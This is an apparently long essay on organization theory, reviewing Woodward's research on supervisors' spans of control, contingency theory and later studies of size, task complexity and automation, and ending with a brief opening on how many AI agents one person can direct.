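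Another possible explanation for the narrow spans is that mistakes are expensive. Garicano's manager is always busy, so a worker with a question will often have to wait. Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the wait. If questions arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is the average time per answer, multiplied by the share of time the manager is busy and divided by the share he is free. If answers take 12 minutes on average, workers wait an average of 12 minutes when the manager is busy half the time and 108 minutes when he is busy 90% of the time.

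A firm may accept such delays if the worker can put the faulty part aside and start on another, but not if pressure is rising in a reactor. In the invented process plant, a supervisor with 13 workers instead of 250 would spend only about 5% of his time on their questions, and the average wait would be under a minute. The firm would pay for a lot of idle time, but the supervisor's wages are small compared with the cost of a ruined batch or an explosion. He can also use the quiet hours to plan maintenance and keep records.

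Narrow spans might also lead to better decisions, even without an emergency. In a laboratory experiment that Mintzberg describes, Rocco Carzo and John Yanouzas had groups of fifteen people estimate demand for a product and order stock. Some groups had four levels, with two subordinates under each manager. Others had one person in charge of the other fourteen. Both kinds of group took about the same time, but those with narrow spans made more profit, perhaps because managers at the intermediate levels rechecked decisions. Ordering stock is very different from running a chemical plant, so the experiment shows only that extra supervisors can be worth having when errors cost money.

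It is also possible that the exceptions in process plants are rare but very hard. With *p* at 2%, the formula gives a span of 13 if *h* is about 3.8. The supervisor would then spend nearly four hours on each question that arose from an hour-long job. That is plausible for a fault in a continuous process, though not for a question about how to fit a car door. In a pulp and paper mill, the properties of the material at one stage depend on its properties at several others, and an uncontrolled variation can pass along the whole process. The operator who notices the trouble may be a long way from its source. Researchers who redesigned jobs in one such mill tried to help whole groups learn to control these variations, since no individual could do it from his own post.

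Garicano's formula would fit the narrow spans in process plants if exceptions there were hard, but that fit would be weak evidence. Nobody measured *h* or *p* in Woodward's plants, and with a free choice of *h* the formula can produce any span. The formula also relies on questions arriving steadily enough for the manager to answer them one at a time. A serious fault in a process plant may set off alarms at several posts at once, so that every operator needs the supervisor for an hour and then nobody needs him for a week. A yearly average would hide the hour when he is most needed.

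The shortage of operators is the best supported of these explanations, mainly because of the steel companies, but it doesn't explain why Woodward also found narrow spans among middle managers in process production. They had no shortage of subordinates, since these firms employed so many first-line supervisors. Mintzberg attributes their narrow spans to specialists who worked in small teams and task forces. This is mutual adjustment again, and it suggests that hard problems kept groups small, at least among managers and technical staff.

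Evidence on how first-level supervisors spend their time could help distinguish between these explanations. If a supervisor has 13 operators only because the plant needs no more, he should have time to spare, and the firm should be able to give him a second crew without harm. If the reason is that errors do serious damage, he should also have time to spare, but a second crew would make the plant less safe. If the reason is that exceptions are hard to resolve, he and his operators should spend long periods diagnosing problems together.

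## Contingency theory and the link between structure and success

Woodward claimed that the most common structure for each type of production was also the better one. She found that successful firms were close to the typical structure for their type and unsuccessful firms were further from it. Without this link to success, a manager would have less reason to aim for the span of about 48 that is common in mass production, since firms might simply have copied it from each other.

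### Typical firms and successful firms

Van Niekerk quotes the 1958 pamphlet on the successful firms: "Many of their organizational characteristics approximated to the median of their production group". For example, the median unit-production firm had three levels of authority, so a successful firm of that type probably had three as well.

Woodward's team rated a firm's success by the quality of its management as well as its commercial results. This is a weakness because a judgment of management quality, unlike profits or market share, can reflect the researcher's own views about structure. A researcher who admired conventional structures might rate a firm's managers highly for having one, and the firm would then count as successful partly because it was typical.

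Neither Mintzberg nor van Niekerk gives the number of firms that the team rated as successful or unsuccessful. The groups must have been small, since each type had only 23 to 31 firms in Woodward's comparisons. If the team had picked the best and worst fifth of each type, each group would have had about five or six firms. Readers also can't tell from the word "many" which characteristics were close to the median, and neither writer singles out the first-line span.

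The clearest result was that most of the successful large-batch firms defined their managers' duties precisely on paper, and none of the unsuccessful ones did. In process production, such definitions were more often associated with failure. Following the textbook rules was associated with success only in mass production, which helps explain why it had seemed to make no difference in the survey as a whole. Van Niekerk points out that many of the classical writers had learned about management in large-batch and mass production, so their advice suited that kind of factory.

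Chief executives' spans followed a similar pattern. Every successful firm whose chief executive had ten or more direct subordinates was a process producer. These included the five successful firms whose chief executives had more than twelve, which had seemed to contradict Urwick's limit.

Woodward concluded that "there can be no one best way of organizing a business". If her finding holds for first-line spans, a foreman with 45 workers has nearly the right number in mass production, where the average is 48, but 22 too many in unit production and 32 too many in process production.

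Two other 1960s studies in contingency theory reached conclusions similar to Woodward's, but they emphasized a firm's environment rather than its production technology. In Scotland, Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker found that electronics firms coped better with a changing environment if they had organic structures, in which jobs are loosely defined, while textile firms, whose environment was stable, did better with bureaucratic ones. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard compared high and low performers in three industries. In plastics, where conditions were complex and changed quickly, the high performers had departments that differed greatly from one another and special arrangements to coordinate them. In the simpler and more stable container industry, the high performers relied on the hierarchy instead, and food firms fell in between.

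### The argument from technology to structure

Woodward's finding is a pattern, and van Niekerk notes the complaint that she did not explain it in causal terms. The contingency argument that would explain it has four premises:

1. A firm's technology determines the tasks its workers do.
2. Those tasks determine what the workers need from their supervisors and managers.
3. Firms whose structures meet these needs do better than firms whose structures do not.
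4. Firms therefore move towards the structures that meet the needs, or they fail.

If all four are true, firms with the same technology should come to resemble each other, and the few that do not should perform poorly.

Technology seems to predict a good deal about a firm's tasks, but firms with mixed production have no single set of tasks. British Rail, in Dawson's example, overhauled preserved steam locomotives one at a time but made mainline coaches in large batches. Firms that share a technology can also differ in how often their products change. A car maker that brings out a new model every year gives its foremen different problems from one that keeps the same model for ten. Edward Harvey therefore ranked 43 industrial organizations in 1968 by how varied and changeable their products were. Van Niekerk reports that Harvey's results broadly supported Woodward's. Firms with more stable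 products had more levels of authority, more specialized departments and a higher proportion of managers.

The Durham coal mines are a counterexample to a strict version of this premise, because the same conveyor needed much more supervision under one division of the work than under another. Mintzberg's version is looser. He places four properties of the work between a firm's circumstances and its structure: how easy the work is to understand, how predictable it is, how varied it is, and how quickly the firm has to respond. Machinery affects the first two, and the environment affects all four. Two workshops with identical lathes may therefore need different amounts of supervision if one has six months to fill an order and the other has two days.

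The best support for a link between structure and success comes from Pradip Khandwalla, who compared 79 American manufacturing firms in the early 1970s. He divided them into two groups matched for size, industry and other factors, but with profits averaging 30% of net worth in one group and 6% in the other. As in South Essex, the successful firms had structures closer to the average. Because the groups were matched, it is unlikely that this was only because the successful firms were larger or in better industries. Khandwalla also obtained confirming results from 103 Canadian firms.

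No single structural feature had a correlation with profit above 0.10 in Khandwalla's American sample. The profitable firms differed from the others in how their features went together. Eight correlations between features held in both groups, eleven held only among the profitable firms, and two held only among the others. A centralized firm could do well, for instance, if it was also small and had few formal controls or specialist staff.

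Mintzberg draws two hypotheses from studies like these. Under the congruence hypothesis, a structure works if it matches the firm's situation. Under the configuration hypothesis, it works if its parts match one another. Woodward's success finding is compatible with both, since a typical firm's features are likely to suit both its technology and each other. John Child's study of four airlines favours the configuration hypothesis. The two best performers worked in almost identical situations but had very different structures, and each was more internally consistent than the poorer performers.

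Which of these hypotheses is right matters to a firm that wants to change its spans. If it copied a mass producer's wide span without hiring the specialists who plan the work, the foreman would face all the questions those specialists normally settle.

Van de Ven and Drazin (1984), in *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory*, distinguish three meanings researchers give to "fit". The first is that firms in a given situation tend to have a particular structure. The second is that firms perform better when one feature of their structure suits their situation, and the third is that they perform better when the features in a whole set are consistent with one another. Woodward's chart of first-line supervisors' spans of control is evidence only of the first kind of fit.

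Woodward surveyed each firm at one time, so she could not observe firms moving towards a better structure. A firm's success may even have shaped its structure, which is the reverse of what the argument requires. Suppose a mass producer with 48 workers under each foreman loses half its orders, lays off half its workers and keeps all its foremen. A researcher who visits that month will find an unsuccessful firm with an untypical span of 24, but the failure led to the span. A profitable firm may have a typical structure because it can afford the usual specialists.

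According to Mintzberg, researchers assumed that circumstances shape structure because structure seems easier to change. For example, a firm can decentralize but cannot abolish competition. This reasoning is less convincing for technology, because firms choose their products and machines. Firms also take time to adapt their structures, so a survey may record a structure that suited the firm's situation several years earlier.

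Firms in South Essex cannot have adapted very quickly. If every firm with an unsuitable structure had quickly reorganized or closed, the team would have found no unsuccessful firms with untypical structures to compare with the others.

The thesis *Handling Complexity in a Small Engineering Business* follows a struggling division of Dunlop in Coventry from 1974 to 1977. The division made tooling to order and built special-purpose machines, and it had declared a profit in only one year since its creation in 1970. Its departments coordinated badly, and managers knew little about what was happening on the shop floor, where people passed on information by word of mouth and handwritten lists. The thesis supports Woodward's view that close coordination is vital in unit production. Better coordination brought some improvement, but the organization could not handle its work, and management's main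 remedy was to simplify that work by eventually closing the tooling side of the business.

### Zwerman's firms in Minneapolis

William Zwerman repeated Woodward's study with a slightly different mix of firms, 55 in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, and published his results in 1970. Van Niekerk reports that they generally confirmed Woodward's findings, which makes it less likely that her typology fitted the firms of South Essex by luck. This confirmation concerns the link between technology and structure. Van Niekerk mentions no separate result on whether Zwerman's successful firms were also the typical ones, so the study does not clearly support that part of Woodward's claim.

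Zwerman also found that firms whose owners did not manage them tended to have more levels of management, wider spans at the top and lower labour costs than firms run by their owners. Woodward's technology groups could therefore differ partly because some kinds of production attract more owner-managers than others. An owner who runs a small workshop may have only a few people report to him because he likes to know everything that goes on, regardless of what the workshop makes.

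Zwerman's study generally confirmed Woodward's findings, but it found no link between production technology and the first-line supervisor's span. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this if the true gap was as large as in South Essex. The statistical method might be responsible, because a test for a steady rise or fall could miss Woodward's curved pattern. Mintzberg complains that most techniques in this field assume straight-line relationships, although the few researchers who looked for curved ones usually found them. American firms may also have organized their first line differently, in which case Woodward's averages would describe British practice more than the needs of a technology.

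### Managers' choices

Contingency theory can seem to leave managers little to do except discover the structure their circumstances require. Child (1972), in *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance*, objected that this leaves out politics. The people who hold power in an organization decide its strategy, and he called their decisions strategic choice. They choose its structure, and they can also influence its environment and decide what level of performance is good enough.

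The last of these choices damages the contingency argument most. Suppose a firm could earn a 12% return with 48 workers under each foreman, but its owners prefer groups of 25 and are content with 10%. Unless a competitor or a lender forces them to do better, they can keep the smaller groups for decades. The third premise would still be true, because the wider span would be more profitable, but the fourth would be false.

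Woodward had already acknowledged that managers choose their technology indirectly, by choosing their business. How much choice they have after that may depend on the work. In *From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations*, Perrow (2010) gives a summary of her finding that he admits is crude, which is that routine processes allowed centralized control while nonroutine ones required decentralization. "Allowed" is weaker than "required", so if Perrow's wording is right, managers of routine production have more freedom in how they organize it. That might be one reason spans in mass production varied so much.

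The best-known reply came from the organization theorist Lex Donaldson. He also criticized Woodward's work on technology, structure and performance in a 1976 publication listed in UNSW's *Select Publications*. His model is called structural adaptation to regain fit, or SARFIT. In this model, according to Managing Research Library's *contingency theory*, managers respond to their environment by adopting strategies, which create contingencies such as size, technology and diversification.

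A hypothetical firm that makes pumps to order decides to produce them in large batches. Its foremen still have about 20 workers each, and it has no scheduling department. Costs stay high and profits fall. After a year or two, the firm hires schedulers and gives each foreman more workers, and profits recover. On Donaldson's account, the managers chose the technology and how long to delay reorganizing, but they did not choose which structure would make batch production profitable.

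This account incorporates much of Child's point about technology but keeps the link between fit and performance. It also predicts that after a firm changes its technology, its performance will fall until its structure changes too. Woodward's survey could not test this prediction; researchers would have to follow firms for several years. Child could still reply that profits may never fall far enough to force a change in structure.

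Donaldson saw gaps in the classical theory. According to Hayashi's (林) critique of Donaldson's later work, *修正コンティンジェンシー理論批判*, Donaldson asked why managers would leave a structure that fits, how they would know what fits, and why they would reorganize if the best they could expect was their old level of performance. His first answer was "quasi-fit", a structure that suits the situation only partly but better than the old one. Managers can move to a quasi-fit knowing only the right direction. His second answer was "hetero-performance", which means that some fits produce higher performance than others. For example, a firm that fits its situation at a larger size may earn more than one that fits at a smaller size, which gives managers a reason to grow and put up with a misfit for a while.

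Quasi-fit makes the theory more realistic but less useful for setting spans. If a firm can do reasonably well with a partial fit, then foremen in similar factories may keep supervising 35, 48 or 60 workers, and we can't use contingency theory to determine which number is best.

### From technology to control systems

Woodward changed her account in the years after the survey. Her production types predicted structure well at the two ends of the scale but less well in the middle, where firms with similar machines could have quite different structures. She therefore began a second project, based on the hypothesis that in batch production the control system linked technology to structure and would make structure predictable.

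A control system is how managers set targets, check results and correct the work. One company with a very thorough system divided its costs into wages, repairs and maintenance, losses and depreciation, and fuel, water and power. Each department manager had targets for every cost category, for quantity and for quality, and a shelf of manuals prescribed the details of his job. Another company might make the same goods on the same machines and leave most of this to the foreman's judgement.

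The results appeared in *Industrial Organization: Behaviour and Control* (1970), which Woodward edited. In their paper on managerial control, she and Reeves asked whether people, procedures or machines exercised control, and whether it was unitary, with one consistent set of standards, or fragmented, with different departments setting their own. The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management also lists a chapter she wrote with J. Rackham on measuring technical variables, a response to the problem that her original types were rather crude.

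Control was mostly unitary in unit and process production, but it varied much more in large-batch and mass production, where it was often fragmented. A foreman might have an inspector who wanted him to slow down, a scheduler who wanted the order out by Friday and an accountant who would not approve overtime. Settling such conflicts takes time he could spend on his workers. Two foremen with the same machines could therefore have different maximum spans, depending on how well the specialists above them had coordinated their demands. This is an inference from the theory, but it would help explain the wide range of spans in mass production, which the three production types alone cannot explain.

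Including the control system also gave managers a larger role in the theory, because managers of a batch factory can redesign its targets and procedures without replacing any machines.

### Whether Woodward was a technological determinist

Critics have often called Woodward a technological determinist, someone who believes that technology determines how people organize. Some of her language in 1958 encouraged this reading, since she described technologies as imposing demands that an appropriate form of organization had to meet. She also thought that technology strongly influenced industrial relations, which seemed more harmonious in unit and process production than in mass production. But she accepted that some managers handled labour problems more skilfully than others, while maintaining that mass production made their task harder.

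Woodward's finding about success is hard to reconcile with strict determinism. If technology had dictated structure, all firms of one type would have had the same structure, and none could have done worse by having a different one. Woodward found several structures within each type and claimed that some worked better than others. Orlikowski (2010), in *Technology and organization*, sees the finding as an argument against technological determinism, and *Woodward, Joan* describes the accusation of determinism as unjust.

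Woodward did hold that once a firm has chosen its technology, it must adopt a suitable structure to prosper. This weaker view resembles determinism, and Child's objection applies to it as well, because owners can settle for less than the best results. Woodward's later work on control systems moved further from determinism, since a batch producer's technology no longer determined even which structure would be suitable.

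## Firm size, task complexity and other explanations of span

Woodward's scale of technical complexity combines at least three properties of production. From unit to process production, firms make longer runs of the same product, machines do more of the work, and managers can predict the results with more confidence. These properties can vary separately, so it matters which of them affects a supervisor's span. Researchers who measured technology in other ways often found that a firm's size predicted its structure better than technology did. Collins and Hull attributed the rise and fall in first-line spans to size and task complexity.

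### What the technical complexity scale measures

In the version of Woodward's list that Dawson reprints, a workshop that makes suits to measure and a firm that builds radio transmitting stations are both unit producers. A foreman in the workshop has seen thousands of suits and can predict fairly accurately how long the next one will take, while the engineer in charge of a new transmitter may be wrong by months. The two firms have similar batch sizes but differ greatly in the predictability that Woodward said her scale measured.

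William Starbuck proposed in 1965 that Woodward's scale really measured the smoothness of production. Output is irregular in a job shop, comes off an assembly line as regular separate items, and is continuous in a refinery. According to Mintzberg, most later reviewers preferred this description. It fits the order of the production types well, but we can't tell from the smoothness of production how often workers need help, because one continuous process may need small corrections all day and another may need none for a month.

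Mintzberg also separates two properties of equipment, which he adapts from John Hunt. Regulation is how far the equipment controls the operator's work, and sophistication is how difficult the equipment is to understand. A car is sophisticated but easy to operate, and most drivers don't know how it works. A scalpel is simple, but a surgeon needs years of training to use it.

The distinction matters for spans because regulation and sophistication affect different people. Regulation changes what an operator has to decide, and so what he has to ask his foreman. Sophistication mostly makes work for the engineers who design the equipment and the technicians who maintain it, many of whom don't report to a production foreman. A factory could therefore install much more sophisticated machines without changing its first-line spans, if the operators' jobs stayed the same.

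Computer-controlled machine tools have made a single scale even harder to defend. A shop that uses them to cut small batches of aircraft parts is near the bottom of Woodward's scale by batch size and near the top by automation. Frank Hull and Paul Collins called this Woodward's "missing type" in *High-Technology Batch Production Systems* (1987), which separates technically advanced batch production from the traditional kind. This type was probably rare in South Essex in the 1950s, when skilled operators usually filled small orders on simple machines. Dawson notes that computer-controlled plant can switch between products with very little cost or delay, which removes the old reason for not using elaborate equipment for small batches.

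In such a shop, the foreman's span may depend on who writes the programs. Dawson describes research by Barry Wilkinson, who found that managers usually gave the more skilled programming work to specialists but in a few cases had machine operators trained to do it. Some operators whose employers kept them away from programming studied it in their spare time and made their own keys to the control boxes. If specialists write the programs, operators can ask them many of the questions they would otherwise ask the foreman, so two shops with the same machines and orders could need different numbers of foremen.

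### Workflow integration and product change

The Aston group tried to measure technology on a scale that would also work outside manufacturing. Van Niekerk reports that David Hickson, Derek Pugh and Diana Pheysey separately assessed how automated the equipment was, how rigidly one operation followed another, whether the organization checked its output against exact standards or relied on opinion, and how continuous the flow of work was. The scores were highly correlated, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a common dimension behind several measures, to combine them into a single variable called workflow integration.

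A car factory, a food manufacturer and a swimming baths department all scored high, while retail stores, an education department and a building firm scored low. These results make sense as descriptions of equipment, since a swimming pool's pumps and filters run automatically and can do little else. But rigid equipment probably does not affect a pool supervisor in the same way as an assembly line foreman. Pool attendants spend their day watching swimmers, and the pumps have little to do with how much supervision that takes.

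Edward Harvey, whose results broadly supported Woodward's, used product change instead. He counted how many times a firm's products had changed in ten years and the average number of different kinds of product it had offered over that period. Mintzberg objects that this no longer measures technology. A fashion house and a firm that has made the same hat for years could own identical sewing machines, although a firm's products may well influence which equipment it uses. He also wonders how Harvey's count would work for unit producers, who in Woodward's account changed their products almost daily.

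Another objection comes from research on process firms by Robert Keller, John Slocum and Gerald Susman, who found that task uncertainty influenced the firms' structures more than environmental uncertainty did. Mintzberg therefore doubts that product change captures what is important about technology. A refinery may sell the same grades of petrol for ten years, but its operators may still face difficult faults.

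### The Aston studies and the effect of size

In 1969, Hickson, Pugh and Pheysey published a test of Woodward's conclusions on 52 organizations in the English Midlands, 31 of them manufacturers. According to van Niekerk, workflow integration had no important relationship with the main features of structure, such as how far an organization relied on specialists and written procedures. Size was a much better predictor. The researchers concluded that their sample did not support the "technological imperative", the idea that operations technology is the main influence on structure.

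One exception was the ratio of subordinates to supervisors, which correlated with workflow integration but not with the other circumstances the group measured. The same was true of the share of employees who supervised the workflow and the shares who worked in design, methods and inspection. The Aston study is therefore a strong objection to Woodward's broader claims about how firms organize themselves, but a weak objection to the claim that technology affects how many workers a supervisor has.

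The group also placed the manufacturers on a scale of "production continuity" based on Woodward's categories. The scale was moderately related to structure, but the relationships became unimportant once the researchers took size into account.

Hickson and his colleagues suggested that firm size could reconcile their results with Woodward's. Her smallest firms had about 100 employees, while theirs had 250. In a small firm everyone works close to the shop floor, so the demands of production affect the whole organization. In a large one, specialist departments, standard procedures and paperwork separate most managers from production, so technology affects only the jobs closest to production. On this account, the first-line supervisor's span should depend on technology in firms of every size, because he works close to production even in large firms.

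John Child and Roger Mansfield repeated the Aston work between late 1967 and the end of 1969 with 83 British organizations in six industries, including electronics, confectionery, insurance and daily newspapers. These organizations averaged 1,542 employees, compared with 3,370 in the Aston study. Van Niekerk reports that size was again more closely related to structure than technology was, and by a wider margin. As in the Aston study, technology was most strongly associated with supporting activities close to the workflow. Among the manufacturers, it also had a moderate positive relationship with the chief executive's span, as in Woodward's South Essex study.

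Child and Mansfield also noticed that the separate parts of workflow integration were related to structure in different ways. A single score can hide these differences. Suppose that automation narrows first-line spans because fewer operators remain, while a rigid sequence of operations widens them because workers have fewer decisions to make. A plant with a lot of both would have a very high score but an ordinary span. A researcher who looked only at the combined score could then conclude that technology had no effect on span, even though both parts affected it.

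Literature reviews give some support to the idea that technology matters most near the shop floor. Reimann and Inzerilli (1979), in *A Comparative Analysis of Empirical Research on Technology and Structure*, sorted earlier research by the level of organization it covered. Studies of workflow or subunits generally found strong relationships between technology and structure. The inconsistent results all came from studies of whole organizations, where both technology and structure are especially hard to measure.

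The meta-analysis *Understanding Technology-Structure Relationships* combines results from many studies to test the usual explanations for why they disagree. How the studies defined technology generally did not affect the relationship they found between technology and structure, so differences in definition may explain less of the disagreement than researchers thought. The size of the organization generally made no difference either, contrary to the Aston group's suggestion that technology matters more in small firms. The results did depend on the size of the units that researchers analyzed and on whether they mixed industrial sectors in one sample. The Aston study covered whole organizations and put swimming baths in the same sample as car factories, so its weak results for technology are not very surprising.

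A meta-analysis of structure in general can't settle the question of first-line spans, however. It would be most informative about features that rise or fall steadily with technology, because ordinary correlations measure those relationships well.

### A bent pattern in a straight-line test

Peter Blau, Cecilia Falbe, William McKinley and Phelps Tracy studied manufacturers in New Jersey for *Technology and Organization in Manufacturing* (1976). They found Woodward's pattern only when they allowed mass production to differ from both of her other types, not when they treated the three types as a scale and looked for a steady trend along it.

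The same choice matters for Woodward's own averages. If we number the types 1, 2 and 3 and count each firm once, a straight line accounts for only about 8% of the variation between the types.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the average spans of the three types, or by adding a term to the equation that lets the line bend. Both methods need more data than a simple correlation, and neither explains why the line bends. To explain that, researchers need to measure something that varies across the three types in the same way as span.

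### Collins and Hull's New Jersey firms

Collins and Hull studied production operations in 95 manufacturing firms, also in New Jersey. They took the curve as established and asked what produced it. They first proposed that it was a by-product of task variability, since the main types of production differ in how often the work departs from routine. After reviewing earlier research, they considered size, task complexity and the automaticity of the machinery, meaning how much it runs by itself.

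In their data, size and task complexity accounted for the differences in span between Woodward's types. Neither production type nor automaticity explained much of the variation in first-line spans. The result for automaticity means that the technological explanation can't be defended by saying Woodward's categories were merely too crude, because a more direct measure of the machinery should then have done better.

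The invented firms in the table show how a curve like Woodward's can arise even if production type has no effect of its own. Every small firm with complex tasks has a span of 15, every large firm with simple tasks has a span of 60, and the firms in between have a span of 30. There are ten firms of each type.

| Type of production | Small firms, complex tasks (span 15) | Small firms, simple tasks (span 30) | Large firms, complex tasks (span 30) | Large firms, simple tasks (span 60) | Average span |
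|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Mass | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 48 |
| Process | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 16.5 |

Production type makes no difference to the span of control among firms of the same size with equally complex tasks, although it appears to have a large effect if we look only at the averages. The small unit producer with simple tasks has a span of 30, and so do the two small mass producers with simple tasks.

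Size and task complexity can explain the curve only if mass producers are, on average, larger than the other two types, or have simpler tasks, or both. Their tasks are plausibly simpler. Their being larger seems to conflict with Woodward's observation that size was unrelated to her scale. But a test for a steady trend could miss a peak in size in the middle of the scale, just as it could miss the peak in spans. The mix of firms could also differ between regions, which might be one reason Zwerman found no link between production type and first-line span in Minneapolis.

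The table has no large process producers with simple tasks and no small mass producers with complex ones, so some comparisons are impossible. Real samples have a milder form of this problem. Among 95 firms spread over several types, only a handful may have an unusual combination of type, size and tasks, and those few provide most of the evidence for separating one explanation from another. Production type may have "explained little variation" partly because little was left to explain after accounting for the variables it usually goes with.

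### What size could mean for a supervisor

A small factory might have four departments of 12 workers, each with its own foreman because the work differs between departments. If orders double and every department grows to 24 workers, the average span doubles even though the work is no easier to supervise, because each foreman could already have supervised more workers.

Growth can also change the foreman's job. A firm with 1,000 employees can afford planners, inspectors and a maintenance crew, who deal with problems that the foreman of a small workshop has to handle himself. These specialists raise his maximum span. Growth within the existing departments raises only his observed span, which will eventually exceed the maximum if nothing else changes.

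The relationship between a firm's size and its average span can also mislead, because both depend on the number of workers. If firms are slow to appoint or dismiss supervisors, size and span will rise and fall together whenever orders do. Part of the relationship would then come from how the two are defined and from the delay in changing the number of supervisors.

Size may conceal an effect of automation. Many process plants have too few operators to fill a wide span. If a researcher measures size by the number of employees, these plants count as small, and their narrow spans look like an effect of size. Automaticity then adds little to the explanation, even though automation may be why there are so few operators. Collins and Hull's weak result for automaticity is therefore compatible with automation narrowing spans by removing workers, but it fits much less well with the idea that automated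 machinery changes how many people a supervisor can handle.

Research on firm size suggests that firms that shrink do not return to their earlier structure. Van Niekerk describes a follow-up by Kerr Inkson and colleagues of 14 organizations over four to five years. Growth brought more specialists and formal procedures, but shrinking did not remove them, an effect the researchers compared to a ratchet. If first-line supervision works similarly, a factory that grows from 200 workers to 400 and then shrinks again may end up with narrower spans than it started with, because it keeps the extra foremen. A comparison of large and small firms at one time would not reveal this.

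### Refutation or mechanism

Suppose a workshop that makes lamps to order switches to making one model in long runs. Each worker repeats a few simple steps, sales rise, and the firm hires more people. Its first-line span goes from 20 to 45. An analyst who holds size and task complexity constant will compare the firm with others that are equally large and have equally simple tasks. He will find that its production type makes no difference, even though the change in production led to the simpler tasks, the larger size and the wider span.

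In this example, technology affects the span through size and complexity. But size and complexity could also be alternative explanations to technology. A firm may be large because it merged with a competitor, and large firms may then find it worthwhile to adopt mass production. The statistical result would be much the same in both cases. A survey taken at one time can't show which factor causes which, so it can't show whether Collins and Hull refuted Woodward or found the mechanism behind her figures.

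Howard Aldrich had already raised this question about the Aston results in 1972, when he reanalyzed the group's data with path analysis. This technique estimates the strength of each link in a causal chain that the researcher specifies in advance. Van Niekerk reports that Aldrich put technology early in the chain because firms choose it deliberately and other decisions about their organization follow from it. In his model, size was partly a result of technology, so technology was again a major influence on structure.

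Pugh and Hickson replied that the Aston group had collected all its data at about the same time, so no analysis of the data, including path analysis, could be evidence for a causal theory. They said that Aldrich's sequence seemed likely in some cases, but so did one in which size came first. Their reply is convincing, and it also applies to citing the Aston results as proof that size causes structure.

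Of the two variables that Collins and Hull credit, task complexity is closer to Woodward's own explanation of why unit production needed close contact between supervisors and skilled workers. If spans are narrow there because the tasks are complex, her explanation was roughly right and her production categories were a rough measure of complexity. Perrow's classification of work by the exceptions it involves would then be a better guide to span than her three types of production.

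Size is more of a rival explanation, since firms grow or shrink for many reasons unrelated to their technology. Bob Hinings and Gloria Lee studied manufacturers in Coventry that differed in size but very little in technology. According to van Niekerk, their findings agreed with the Aston group's apart from minor discrepancies. Size can therefore be related to structure even where technology hardly varies. The Coventry study was small and concerned structure in general, so we can't tell from it how much size adds to a foreman's span.

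Dawson describes three factories, from research by Tom Reeves and Barry Turner, that show how hard it is to separate size from complexity in actual firms. Hollington had 500 employees and made complex electronic equipment in batches. Rose Engineering had 700 and made precise hydraulic equipment, also in batches. Both had constant crises over missing parts, and people spent much of their energy chasing the day's most urgent order. Different departments kept different records of each job's progress.

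Mass Bespoke, which made men's suits and had more than 1,000 employees, was much calmer than the engineering factories because its managers knew both the factory's capacity and how many suits they needed each week. The engineering factories had to plan for far more products, components and sequences of operations. Nine jobs can go through a single machine in 362,880 different orders, and the number grows enormously when each job has to visit several machines.

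A foreman at Hollington or Rose Engineering probably had less time for each worker than a foreman with the same number of workers at Mass Bespoke. If so, task complexity could explain a difference in spans between factories that all worked in batches. But the factory with the simplest planning was also the largest, so size would predict the widest spans there too.

Firms with unusual combinations of production type and task complexity would provide a better test. Tailoring made-to-measure suits is unit production, but its tasks are fairly simple and predictable. Factories made early microchips in quantity, but the work was more complex and less predictable, and they often didn't discover a faulty chip until they had built it into a product. If production type determines the span, the chip factory should have had the wider one, but if task complexity does, the tailoring workshop should have,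 at least if the two were about the same size.

Size and complexity together leave out some obvious influences on a supervisor's work. Luther Gulick, an American writer on public administration, had named diversification of function, time and space. Meier and Bohte took up his scheme in their study of Texas school districts because nobody had done the systematic research he asked for. Diversification of function overlaps with task complexity, since a supervisor whose subordinates all do different jobs has more kinds of problem to understand. Space is a separate influence. A foreman can see forty workers at one long bench, but he may spend half his shift walking if they are spread over a large site.

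### Information technology and robots

Computers can help workers solve problems by themselves, and they can make it easier to ask someone else. These two changes usually came together on Woodward's scale, but computers make it possible to separate them. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and colleagues (2014) compared their effects in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, using data on American and European manufacturers.

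Garicano's formula rests on the idea that managers spend their time on problems their subordinates can't solve. Software for computer-assisted design and manufacturing gives production workers information they would otherwise have to ask for. As the theory predicts, firms with such software gave workers more autonomy and had wider spans. Systems that give plant managers better information about the business had similar effects one level up. Networks that improved communication were associated with less autonomy, because referring a decision to someone higher had become easier.

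The effect of better communication on spans is harder to predict. Suppose a manager can supervise at most 20 workers because they can't solve 25% of their problems. If a network halves the time he spends on each answer, he can supervise 40. But if the firm then trains workers less and the share of problems they can't solve rises to 50%, his maximum span falls back to 20.

These results support Collins and Hull's emphasis on tasks, because the effect of a technology depends on which problems it removes from the manager's work. They are indirect evidence about foremen, however, because Bloom and his colleagues studied spans above the first line, such as the number of people who report directly to a plant manager. The study also mainly shows associations. To get better evidence of cause and effect, the researchers used differences that firms did not choose, including their distance from the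 place where the main business software originated and the national cost of telecommunications, and these comparisons strengthened the results.

In *The Robot Revolution* (2021), Jay Dixon, Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu found that Canadian firms that invested in robots employed more people in total but fewer managers, and the remaining supervisors had wider spans. They suggest that robots make production less variable, so managers don't need to monitor workers as much to protect quality. In line with this, firms with robots were more likely to measure performance well and to pay employees according to their individual results.

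At first sight, robots had the opposite effect to the automation in Woodward's process plants, where spans were narrowest. The difference may come from changes in the workforce. A highly automated process plant has lost most of the workers a supervisor could have managed, whereas the Canadian firms had more employees after they bought robots, and apparently fewer problems that needed a manager.

The supervisor's role with the new equipment could also matter. Dawson reports three roles that John Child identified in the 1980s. Some supervisors came to do little more than provide supplies and equipment, some learned to program, and some took an active part in running the machines. Equipment that diagnoses its own faults also reduces the emergencies that used to take up a foreman's day. A supervisor who only makes sure that materials arrive could probably supervise many more people than one who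 helps to operate the line, even with the same machines.

An average over all kinds of automation can hide these differences. Suppose two factories each have 120 workers and four supervisors, a span of 30. One installs machines that need only 30 operators across three shifts, with one supervisor per shift, so its span falls to 10. The other installs robots that prevent defects, grows to 130 workers and needs only three supervisors, so its span rises to about 43. Their average span is now about 27, so automation seems to have had little effect, although one factory's span fell by two-thirds and the other's rose by nearly half.

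## Bespoke, repeated and continuous work by AI agents

A person who directs an AI agent specifies the task, answers its questions, approves actions it may not take alone, and checks the results. Foremen did much the same for their workers. If the comparison with Woodward's factories holds, the number of agents one person can direct should depend on how much supervision each task requires.

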